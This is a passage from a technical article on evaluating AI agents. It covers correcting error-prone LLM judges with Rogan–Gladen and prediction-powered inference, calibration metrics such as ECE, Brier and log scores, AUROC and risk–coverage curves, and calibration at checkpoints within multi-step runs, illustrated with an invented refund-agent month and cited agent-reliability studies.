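*Catching One in Five* describes an ordering agent whose automatic judge was too lenient to be useful. In 100 test conversations, the automatic check reported no failures, while an analyst confirmed 23 defects, typically an order placed without clear confirmation or a cart containing items the customer had not asked for. Much of the problem was that the software issuing the verdict never read the judging model's notes, which described a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. The software failed a conversation only if the agent gave no response, raised an error or failed a hard-coded test. The conversations came from a program that favored difficult scenarios, so the miss rate with real customers may be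 lower. A shop should still test the final verdict that enters its figures, because testing only the underlying model would not have exposed this fault.

### Correcting the judge's success rate

If the shop knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can work back to the true success rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. Let θ be the true success rate and p the share of runs that the judge passes. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real successes that it passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of real failures that it fails. The judge passes some good runs and some bad ones, so

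p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 reads all 10,000 refund runs and passes 80% of them. The corrected rate is 0.50/0.65 = 76.9%, so about 7,692 decisions stand. The judge passes 7,308 of those and 692 of the 2,308 that fail, for a total of 8,000.

The denominator measures how much the verdicts depend on the truth. For a judge that passes everything, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0, so the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. The check on the ordering agent was close to this, so only human review could show how many defects there were.

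The shop also has to estimate the two error rates from runs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected an AI classifier's results on 65,704 pairs taken from peer reviews, using error rates measured on 164 pairs. It resampled the error rates as well as the papers to calculate its intervals. Intervals based only on the sampling error of the large set would have made the corrected figure look far more precise than it was.

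Prediction-powered inference instead starts with the judge's pass rate on all runs and adds the average difference between the human and AI labels on a random sample. For example, if the judge passes 80.0% of all runs, and in a random sample of 400 runs people pass 310 (77.5%) and the judge passes 322 (80.5%), the estimate is 80.0 + (77.5 − 80.5) = 77.0%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, so with a very poor judge the estimate falls back on the human labels.

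With those 400 labels, the human sample alone has a margin of about 4.1 points. Prediction-powered inference reduces it to about 3.3, but the Rogan–Gladen correction raises it to about 4.6, which is slightly worse than not using the judge. This can happen with real judges too. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction didn't beat using the same number of human labels directly for any of the seven, though it did on an easier benchmark.

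### Where the corrections fail

Prediction-powered inference needs labelled runs that are representative of the runs under study. If the shop reuses labels from a month when 90% of decisions stood, its estimate for a worse month will be biased. Lee and colleagues showed in simulations, however, that the Rogan–Gladen correction tolerates a change in the success rate, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not change.

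That condition can fail badly when the system changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. With one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers but noticeably better on Qwen's. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points. These were exam answers rather than agent runs, but a shop that replaces its model and keeps the old error rates takes the same risk. The shop already audits a random sample each month, so it can use those labels for prediction-powered inference, weighted as before.

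A judge's error rates can differ with the agent's confidence, so applying one pair of rates to every confidence level can mislead, even if the rates come from fresh labels. For example, suppose 880 of 1,000 high-confidence decisions are correct. The judge catches only half of the 120 mistakes because they look plausible, although its specificity over all runs is 0.70. With a sensitivity of 0.95, it passes 836 correct decisions and 60 incorrect ones, or 89.6% of the total. Correcting this figure with the overall error rates gives 91.7%, which is further from the true 88% and makes the agent's high confidence look more justified than it is.

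In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) analyzed the same problem for AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures. Labelling errors unrelated to confidence pull AUROC toward 0.5, which makes every method look weaker. Errors that vary with confidence can raise or lower it and change which method scores best. In their question-answering tests, errors varied with confidence because answer length affected both some confidence scores and some automatic measures of correctness. AI judges were the least affected by length, so Santilli and colleagues recommend using them. They also warn that using the same model to judge answers and to produce confidence could inflate the results.

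This is a reason for the shop to choose a judge built on a different model from the agent's and to keep the stated confidence out of the judge's input. Neither step guarantees independent errors, because two models may both accept the same bad refund. The direct test is to use audited runs to measure the judge's error rates at each level of confidence. Flagged runs are the easiest to get labels for, but error rates from them may not apply to the other 9,000 runs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same objection to convenient validation sets in content moderation, where high-risk material may be harder for a judge to label. Measuring error rates at each level requires many more human labels, particularly of failures at 0.95 confidence, which are rare if the agent performs well. If a group has too few labels to measure the judge's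 error rates, the shop should use the human labels alone for that group and accept a wider margin of error.

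## Computing the calibration metrics

Every metric below starts from one table, which sets the success rate beside each stated confidence. In the invented month, suppose that the 900 audited runs were 500 at 0.95, 250 at 0.85 and 150 at 0.70, and that 430, 195 and 105 of those decisions stood. Together with the reviewer's 600 out of 1,000 at 0.50, and with each audited run counting as ten, the month looks like this:

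| Confidence | Runs | Success rate | Gap | Failures implied by the confidence | Failures estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5,000 | 0.86 | +0.09 | 250 | 700 |
| 0.85 | 2,500 | 0.78 | +0.07 | 375 | 550 |
| 0.70 | 1,500 | 0.70 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 500 | 400 |
| All runs | 10,000 | 0.79 | +0.0525 | 1,575 | 2,100 |

### The signed gap

The signed gap is mean confidence minus success rate, here 0.8425 − 0.79 = +0.0525. The positive gap means the agent is overconfident overall, with 525 more failed decisions than it forecast. The success rate has a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the gap is between about 3 and 7.5 points.

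Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed gap. The refund agent is overconfident overall, but its 0.50 group is underconfident, since 60% of those decisions would have stood. A manager who saw only the overall gap might subtract 0.0525 from every forecast. The signed gap would fall to zero, but the 0.50 forecasts would drop to 0.4475, further from the 60% rate.

Averaging both confidence and success over the 1,900 labelled runs without the weights would give a gap of −0.02, and the agent would look slightly underconfident.

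### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the success rate of each group against its confidence. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The refund agent's points at 0.95 and 0.85 fall below the diagonal, the point at 0.70 is on it, and the point at 0.50 is above it. The agent's forecasts are too extreme at both ends, ranging from 0.50 to 0.95 while its success rates rise only from 0.60 to 0.86.

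On the plot, the point at 0.95 represents half the month's runs and the point at 0.50 represents a tenth, but they look equally important unless the analyst scales the markers by number of runs. Each point also needs an interval. With 500 labels, the success rate at 0.95 is between about 83% and 89%, so the overconfidence is well established. With 150 labels, the rate at 0.70 could be between 63% and 77%, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal partly by luck.

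### Expected calibration error

ECE condenses the diagram into one number, the average absolute gap, with each group of runs, or bin, weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c̄_b − ȳ_b|,

where n_b is the number of runs in bin b, N is the total, c̄_b is the bin's mean confidence and ȳ_b its success rate. For the refund agent this is

0.50 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0725.

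So the stated confidence is off by a little over seven points for a typical run. ECE is 0.02 higher than the signed gap because the underconfidence at 0.50 increases ECE but reduces the signed gap.

ECE averages absolute errors, so the shop cannot tell from it alone whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. The agent's confidence can also be dangerously wrong on a small group of runs without changing the ECE much. If 100 of the 10,000 runs had a confidence of 0.99 and half of them failed, they would add only about 0.005 to the ECE.

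A useless forecast can also have a low ECE, since a constant forecast of 0.79 would have an ECE of zero for this month. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which compares ways of getting a confidence out of a model, reports a similar problem on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning questions. Some methods that learn from labelled examples reach an ECE near zero by flattening all the scores toward one value, so the paper highlights the best AUROC in each column of its BBEH results but not the best ECE.

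### Why ECE depends on the bins

The refund agent uses four values, so its runs fall into four natural groups, but a careless choice of bins can still change the ECE. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the ECE is 0.0725 if the 0.50 runs go into the lower bin. It is 0.0525 if they go into the upper bin, which then contains all the runs.

An agent that can state any number needs wider bins, and errors inside a bin can cancel. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, given unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error. They also show that for any set of bins, a forecaster can have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49 by overestimating half the time and underestimating the other half within every bin. For an image classifier, they measured an error of about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins, but finer bins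 showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Finer bins have the opposite problem of inflating ECE, because each contains fewer runs. Suppose the refund agent were perfectly calibrated and the shop labelled 100 runs, split 50, 25, 15 and 10 among the four confidence values. The success rate in each group would still differ from the stated confidence by chance, and because ECE uses absolute differences, the high and low ones would not cancel. On average the shop would measure an ECE of about 0.054, even though the agent's true calibration error is zero. With 1,000 labelled runs, the average would be about 0.017.

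With the month's 1,900 labels, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of about 0.014 because of sampling noise. The refund agent's ECE is 0.0725, so most of its measured error is real miscalibration. This baseline is easy to simulate, and a published ECE is hard to interpret without it.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied the bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, generated artificial data from the curves so that they knew the true calibration error, and compared each method's estimate with it. The usual ECE was most biased for perfectly calibrated models, so an evaluator is likely to understate the improvement when an agent goes from mediocre to good calibration. The bias also affected the choice between three methods of correcting a model's confidence. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the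 best method for only three of the ten classifiers.

### Equal-mass bins and debiased estimates

Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. If most forecasts are high, nearly all the runs land in the top bin. Equal-mass bins contain equal numbers of runs, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they consistently reduced the bias. The gain was largest where the confidences were most skewed, and skewed confidences are common for agents. For an agent like the shop's, though, equal-mass bins would split identical forecasts arbitrarily between bins, so it is better to group the runs by stated confidence.

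Equal-mass bins still leave some noise in each gap. A debiased estimate subtracts the amount that chance would be expected to contribute. Weather forecasters developed the correction, and Kumar and colleagues give it for the squared error:

squared calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × [(c_b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b) / (n_b − 1)].

Suppose the shop had only 200 labels, split 100, 50, 30 and 20 among the bins, with the same success rates as in the table. Without the correction, the squared error would be 0.0063. The correction removes 0.0038 and leaves 0.0024, so chance alone would be expected to account for about 60% of the uncorrected figure. Using four times as many bins requires about twice as many labels for a reliable estimate with the correction, and about four times as many without it.

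The ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no such simple formula. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes Kumar and colleagues' procedure for this case. The evaluator treats each observed success rate as the mean of a normal distribution with variance ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/n_b, draws new rates from it many times, and recomputes the ECE each time. The average increase over the original ECE estimates the bias. Subtracting this estimate lowers the ECE for the 200 labels from 0.0725 to about 0.059. Most of the correction comes from the 0.70 group, where the observed gap was zero, so redrawing the rate can only increase it.

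Roelofs and colleagues also propose a method that avoids choosing the number of bins in advance. It increases the number of equal-mass bins as long as the success rate still rises from each bin to the next. Both this method and the debiased estimate did better than the usual method. On realistic data, the new method's average bias was about a third smaller than the debiased estimate's, but the debiased estimate did better for perfectly calibrated models.

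*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a debiased estimate can be slightly negative when the true error is small. The evaluator should report the negative value, since rounding it up to zero reintroduces some of the bias. The review also warns that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides a confidence interval for the squared version of the error, using an estimator that leaves out bins with fewer than two cases.

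None of this makes up for a lack of labels. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues with evenly spread confidences, even the best method needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a calibration error of two points, and with fewer than 500 it could reliably detect only errors above ten points. An agent that uses only four confidence values is easier to check, but a team with 200 labels is still unlikely to notice if its agent becomes two points more overconfident.

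### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − Y_i)².

A lower Brier score is better. A refund decision reported with 0.95 confidence contributes 0.0025 if it stands and 0.9025 if it fails. The average over the month is 0.1649. If the agent had reported 0.79, the share of decisions that stood, for every request, its score would have been almost the same, at 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.1659.

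A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 explains why the two are so close:

Brier = reliability − resolution + base-rate term.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and higher is better. The base-rate term, 0.79 × 0.21, is the score of the constant forecast and depends only on how often the agent succeeds.

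| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.50 × 0.09² + 0.25 × 0.07² + 0.15 × 0² + 0.10 × 0.10² | 0.0063 |
| Resolution | 0.50 × 0.07² + 0.25 × 0.01² + 0.15 × 0.09² + 0.10 × 0.19² | 0.0073 |
| Base-rate term | 0.79 × 0.21 | 0.1659 |
| Brier score | 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.1659 | 0.1649 |

The agent gains 0.0073 by separating higher-risk requests from lower-risk ones but loses 0.0063 because its probabilities are miscalibrated, which leaves a net gain of 0.0010. With 1,900 labels, the margin of error on the net gain is about 0.0055, so the shop cannot be sure that the agent's forecasts are better than a constant forecast.

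The shop could recover most of the loss. If it replaced 0.95 with 0.86, 0.85 with 0.78 and 0.50 with 0.60, the score on the same data would be 0.1586. The shop would have to confirm the improvement on a later month, because it took the replacement values from the same outcomes it used for scoring. The small resolution is harder to fix, because relabelling the four groups cannot increase it. The agent would have to sort the requests better.

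Because the base-rate term dominates, Brier scores are hard to compare between agents that succeed at different rates. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 confidence scores 0.0475, far better than the refund agent, even though its forecasts don't distinguish successes from failures. Dividing each agent's score by its constant forecast's score makes the comparison easier. The refund agent's Brier score is 0.6% lower than its constant forecast's, while the other agent's equals its constant forecast's.

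### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log loss, punishes confident failures more heavily:

log score = −(1/N) × Σ [Y_i ln c_i + (1 − Y_i) ln(1 − c_i)].

Lower log loss is also better. A failed run adds 0.69 to the total at a confidence of 0.50, 3.00 at 0.95 and 6.91 at 0.999, with no upper limit. In the Brier score, a single run adds at most 1 to the sum before averaging. Lin and colleagues note that both scores are strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its true probability.

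The refund agent's log score is 0.529, slightly worse than the 0.514 for a constant forecast of 0.79, although the agent does slightly better on the Brier score. The ranking reverses because the log score penalizes the 700 failures at 0.95 more heavily. Neither difference is larger than its sampling error. A shop that fears confident mistakes most has a reason to prefer the log score, but it should choose the score before seeing the results, since the choice can change which forecast ranks higher.

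One failed run with a confidence of 1.00 makes the average log loss infinite. Evaluators usually avoid this by capping confidence at, say, 0.99 or 0.999. The cap can determine which of two agents ranks higher, so it belongs in the report.

### AUROC and tied forecasts

AUROC uses only the order of the forecasts, not their values. To compute it for the refund agent, the shop pairs each of the 7,900 successes with each of the 2,100 failures, which makes 16.59 million pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 48.8% of them. The two are tied in another 28.9%, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is 0.488 + 0.289/2 = 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

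Any correction that keeps the confidence values in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. For example, if the agent had reported 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04 instead of its four values, its AUROC would still be 0.63, even though its stated confidence would be badly miscalibrated.

Ties matter more for agents than for most classifiers because agents tend to repeat a few round confidence values. Rabanser and colleagues' formula counts a pair only when the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure, so ties get no credit. Applied as written to the refund table, it gives 0.49, which makes the agent look no better than chance. Standard software gives ties half credit, and evaluators should check that theirs does.

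AUROC also averages over every threshold, including many the shop would never use. The shop needs to know how many bad decisions reach the reviewer. She sees 10% of the runs and finds 400 of the 2,100 bad decisions, or 19%. A random 10% would contain 210, so the forecast nearly doubles the number she finds, but 1,700 still get through.

### Error rate against the share accepted

A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off. The evaluator sorts the runs from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the runs accepted at each threshold.

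| Runs the agent handles alone | Share accepted | Error rate implied by confidence | Error rate estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 only | 50% | 5.0% | 14.0% |
| 0.85 and above | 75% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.70 and above (current rule) | 90% | 11.9% | 18.9% |
| All | 100% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

If the shop wanted an error rate below 10%, no confidence threshold would achieve it, because even the most confident half of the runs fail 14% of the time. If it took the stated confidences at face value, the shop would wrongly expect to meet that target by accepting every run at 0.85 or above.

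The curve assumes that every error costs the same and that setting a run aside is free. To choose a threshold, the shop has to include the actual costs. Suppose a review costs 5 euros and always catches a bad decision, which would otherwise cost 30 euros. A review then pays for itself when the chance of failure is above 5/30, or 16.7%. The stated confidence of 0.85 implies a 15% chance of failure, so the agent would act without review. But the estimated failure rate in that group is 22%, so the miscalibration would cause 2,500 requests a month to skip a review they should get.

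Lin and colleagues add that stopping an agent partway may leave half-finished work or actions that nobody can undo. The refund agent avoids most of these problems because it forecasts before it pays.

### Calibration in the agent reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., first appeared February 2026) is the broadest of the agent studies discussed here. It reports three of these metrics on scales where higher is better. The calibration score is 1 − ECE, the discrimination score is AUROC, and the Brier measure is 1 minus the Brier score. The refund agent would score 0.93, 0.63 and 0.84, and a constant forecast of 0.79 would score 1.00, 0.50 and 0.83.

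They use the Brier measure alone as the overall score for predictability and describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. The Brier measure is not quite independent of accuracy, because it includes a base-rate term. With constant, perfectly calibrated forecasts, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.75 and one that succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.95. Any rise in predictability may therefore be partly due to a rise in accuracy.

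The later version of the study covers models from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of the 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 GAIA tasks five times. It then rated its confidence from 0 to 100, with access to its full history. Its instructions were to consider, among other things, whether it had run into errors. If the software could not read the reply, it substituted a score based on the number of errors.

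The reliability diagrams show limits to the finding that calibration has improved. On τ-bench every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models were modestly better. Calibration was noticeably better on GAIA, especially for Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model there. Because the same model can be overconfident in one kind of work and underconfident in another, the shop has good reason not to rely on a published figure.

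Rabanser and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the share of tasks accepted. On τ-bench, most of the curves were indistinguishable from random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. So a company could not have used most of these agents' confidence to decide which cases to check, even though discrimination has generally improved on that benchmark. On GAIA, most models showed some ability to select tasks they would get right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did this best, ahead of the newest models. Calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse on the harder GAIA tasks, though models varied a good deal.

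Five attempts at each of 26 tasks give at most 130 runs per model, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The sampling noise calculated above could easily amount to several points of ECE, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little. Noise is less likely to explain severe overconfidence in every model. Faulty labels could also cause apparent overconfidence, and they did in the original 50-task version, where some agents solved a task correctly but were marked wrong. Calibration improved markedly once Rabanser and colleagues removed the tasks with known errors.

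### Results from mid-2026

Two comparisons from summer 2026 include more recent models, but neither measures anything like a refund decision. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores the confidence models assign to their answers and includes one human tester.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Improvement on a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 44% |
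| Human tester | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 22% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy and the Brier score, assuming the usual definition. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best Brier score, but the human tester has the lowest ECE and improves most on a constant forecast. GPT-5 Standard and Claude Opus 4.6 differ in calibration by no more than the variation between runs, so the difference in their Brier scores must come mostly from how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The human gave only 200 answers, too few to determine the order of the top scorers. The benchmark also leaves out refusals, so a model that declines hard questions could look better than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 has 600 scored answers, while the small GPT-5 Nano has only 488.

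In the main comparison of *Confidence Comes from Experience*, asking the model for a probability worked well with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.851 and an ECE of 0.025 with this method, compared with 0.749 and 0.090 for agreement among ten samples. For the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement among samples did better, with an AUROC of 0.810 against 0.785 and an ECE of 0.075 against 0.117. If the same holds for agents, the method that takes the least compute may now be among the better ones. The τ-bench results are a reason to test whether it does before relying on this method.

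### A minimum set of numbers

No metric here can stand in for the others, but a short set covers most of what a reader needs. For the invented month it would look like this:

| Report | Refund agent | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, labels and missing forecasts | 10,000 runs; 1,900 labels; none missing | How much evidence there is |
| Success rate, with interval | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) | How often the agent succeeds |
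| Signed gap | +0.0525 | Whether it promises too much overall |
| Success rate and labels at each confidence | 0.86, 0.78, 0.70, 0.60 from 500, 250, 150 and 1,000 labels | Where it is wrong, and in which direction |
| ECE, with bins and the value expected from chance | 0.0725 over four stated values; about 0.014 if calibrated | How far off a typical forecast is |
| Brier score beside the constant forecast's | 0.1649 against 0.1659 | Whether the forecasts add anything |
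| AUROC, with the rule for ties | 0.63, ties count half | How well it ranks successes above failures |
| Error rate and share accepted at the threshold in use | 18.9% at 90% | What happens under the current rule |

A team with only one or two hundred labels should first report the success rate at the agent's most common confidence level, and either omit ECE or report only its debiased form. For the refund agent, that level is 0.95. The agent handles half the month's requests at this confidence, without supervision, and fails almost three times as often as 0.95 implies.

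## Measuring calibration at different points in a run

The refund agent gives one forecast per run, just before it pays. An agent that works for fifty steps can give a forecast at every step, and its supervisor may have to decide at step 10 whether to let it continue. The forecasts made at step 10 then need to be calibrated on their own. Lin and colleagues define an agent as calibrated over a run if, for each step t, a share p of the runs that reach step t and report a confidence of p there eventually succeed. An agent that is too cautious early in its runs and too confident later does not meet this definition, even if the two errors average out.

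### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

One shortcut to estimate the chance that a run succeeds is to ask the agent how confident it is in each step and multiply the answers. Lin and colleagues use a coin to show why this can fail. Suppose a run succeeds only if both of its two steps do, and each step succeeds half the time. An agent that reports 1/2 for each step is perfectly calibrated about its steps, and the product is 1/4. But the run succeeds with probability 1/2 if both steps need the same coin flip to land heads, and it never succeeds if the first step needs heads and the second needs tails. The agent reports the same step confidences in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can be right in both.

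The missing quantity is the correlation between the steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the two coin examples, ρ is 1 and −1. For a less extreme case, suppose the refund agent finds the right order in 90% of runs and applies the right rule in 90%, with ρ = 0.5 because confusing messages cause both kinds of mistake. It then gets both right in 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 85.5% of runs, while multiplying the two rates gives 81%.

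Multiplication does work if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. A step's ordinary success rate is usually lower than that, because it includes runs that had already gone wrong. Lin and colleagues measured the difference in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, using a planning program to identify steps that took the agent further from its goal. They counted all other steps as correct. The model Qwen3.5-9B had a 62.2% chance of getting through 20 steps without a wrong one, while the product of the 20 separate success rates was 49.0%.

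Multiplying stated confidences can also overestimate the chance of success, because overconfidence about each step compounds. In a separate test, the larger Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, and a chain succeeded if all four answers were right. For math problems in one shared conversation, 42.0% of the chains succeeded. On average, the stated confidences multiplied to 0.840 and the actual accuracies to 0.372. Ignoring the correlation between answers therefore lowered the estimate by 0.048, but overconfidence about single answers raised it by 0.468.

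The product also assumes that a failed step ruins the run. Many agents can repeat a failed search or correct a wrong entry, so a run with a failed step may still succeed. It is safer to ask the agent directly for the probability that the whole run will succeed and to compare the answer with the final outcome.

### Trajectory-checkpoint ECE

Lin and colleagues propose a version of ECE for such forecasts, trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE). A checkpoint is a step at which the evaluator records the agent's forecast for the whole run. The evaluator chooses the checkpoints by a fixed rule, such as every step or every fifth step, without looking at the forecasts. If low confidence can stop a run, the forecasts determine which later checkpoints exist, so the evaluator should turn off this stopping rule during the test or correct for its effect.

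Every forecast then gets the final outcome of its run as its label, so nobody has to judge individual steps. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE of the pooled forecasts from all checkpoints, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts rather than runs. If there is a checkpoint at every step, a fifty-step run counts ten times as much as a five-step run, so Lin and colleagues also report a version that weights all runs equally.

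Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose the shop also asked for a forecast at the first step of all 10,000 invented refund runs, and again at the sixth step of the 4,000 that got that far, usually because the agent needed a photograph from the customer. Every forecast is 0.75. As before, 7,900 decisions stand, including 2,600 of the 4,000 in the longer runs. Exactly 75% of the 14,000 forecasts (10,500) belong to successful runs, so TC-ECE is zero. But the forecasts at step 1 were four points too low, since 79% of those runs succeeded, and the forecasts at step 6 were ten points too high, since only 65% of those did.

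The signed gap at each step shows both errors. It also needs fewer runs than a binned ECE, so the evaluator can report it, with the number of runs, for late steps that few runs reach.

The evaluator resamples whole runs to get a margin of error. Fifty forecasts from one run share a single outcome, so treating them as fifty separate pieces of evidence would make the result look too precise. If the evaluation includes a fitted model, the evaluator should refit it in every resample. On one dataset, refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for fitted methods.

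Another way to prevent cancellation is to compute ECE separately at each step and report the largest value. Small groups inflate ECE, however, so the largest value is usually well above the pooled one even for a calibrated agent. To estimate how far above, the evaluator keeps the same runs, steps and bins and simulates results thousands of times for a forecaster that is calibrated at every step. In Lin and colleagues' first experiment, the simulated ratio of largest to pooled ECE had a median of 2.2 and a 95% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The real agent's ratio of 2.3 was not unusual by this test, although the signed gaps showed a serious problem.

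*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that the known weaknesses of ECE and AUROC carry over to forecasts made during a run, and proposes a strictly proper score for the whole sequence of forecasts. Lin and colleagues use a simpler approach and report a Brier score over the checkpoints and an AUROC alongside TC-ECE.

### A baseline that knows only the step number

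Long runs often go badly, so the step number alone may predict failure. If an agent's confidence falls as a run gets longer, a supervisor might learn just as much by counting steps. To test this, Lin and colleagues fit a logistic model that uses only the step number and compare its forecasts with the agent's.

The baseline must not use the run's final length, because no one supervising a live run has that information. In the first experiment, 77.1% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13.3% of those that reached the six-step limit. Giving the model the final length raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

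The same leak occurs when an evaluator places a checkpoint a quarter or half of the way through finished runs. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published failure predictor and tested it at both percentage-based and fixed-turn checkpoints. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had seen a similar amount of the run.

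A simple baseline can be hard to beat. Hathidara trained a small model to forecast its own success and compared the model's confidence on recorded runs with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output.

| Environment | AUROC of trained confidence | AUROC of step number and output length |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.850 | 0.799 |

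The trained confidence did better only in WebShop, the simulated shopping site. But it contained some information of its own, since its AUROC was still between 0.626 and 0.811 after Hathidara removed the part of the confidence explained by step number and length.

### Experiments on short and long runs

In the first experiment, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B 300 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from more than one article. The agent had up to six steps per question. At each step, it could look up an article or give its answer, and it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, and its TC-ECE over 954 forecasts was 0.125.

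| Step | Mean confidence | Success rate | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration | Runs that reached the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 | −0.072 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 | −0.027 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 | +0.014 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 | +0.263 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 | +0.316 | 29 |
| 6 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 | +0.414 | 15 |

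The agent was underconfident at the start and increasingly overconfident from step 3 onward. After step 3, only the difficult runs were left. The agent lowered its confidence from 0.842 at step 3 to 0.453 at step 6, but the success rate fell further. Only 15 runs reached step 6, so the gap between confidence and success rate at that step is imprecise. The overall shift toward overconfidence is well established, though. The average gap was 0.381 higher at steps 4 to 6 than at steps 1 and 2, with a 95% interval from 0.248 to 0.505.

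The researchers then repeated the experiment with a frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also ran a longer experiment on ALFWorld, with two small open models and a limit of 50 steps. In the table below, "early" means steps 1–2 on HotpotQA and the first ten of the 50 steps on ALFWorld, and "late" means steps 4–6 on HotpotQA and the last ten on ALFWorld.

| Task and model | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | TC-ECE |
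|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.657 | −0.096 | +0.286 | 0.125 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.717 | +0.245 | +0.608 | 0.248 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.514 | −0.117 | +0.420 | 0.209 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.317 | +0.301 | +0.832 | 0.650 |

Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated, and it was overconfident at every step. Its gap late in the run is based on only 13 forecasts. In all four rows, the gap is higher late in the run than early, but whether the early error is overconfidence or underconfidence depends on the model.

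For Gemini, stated confidence ranked runs clearly better than the step number did, because nearly all the runs were about equally short and the step number carried almost no information. For Qwen2.5-32B, stated confidence and the step number had similar AUROCs (0.591 and 0.562), and the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

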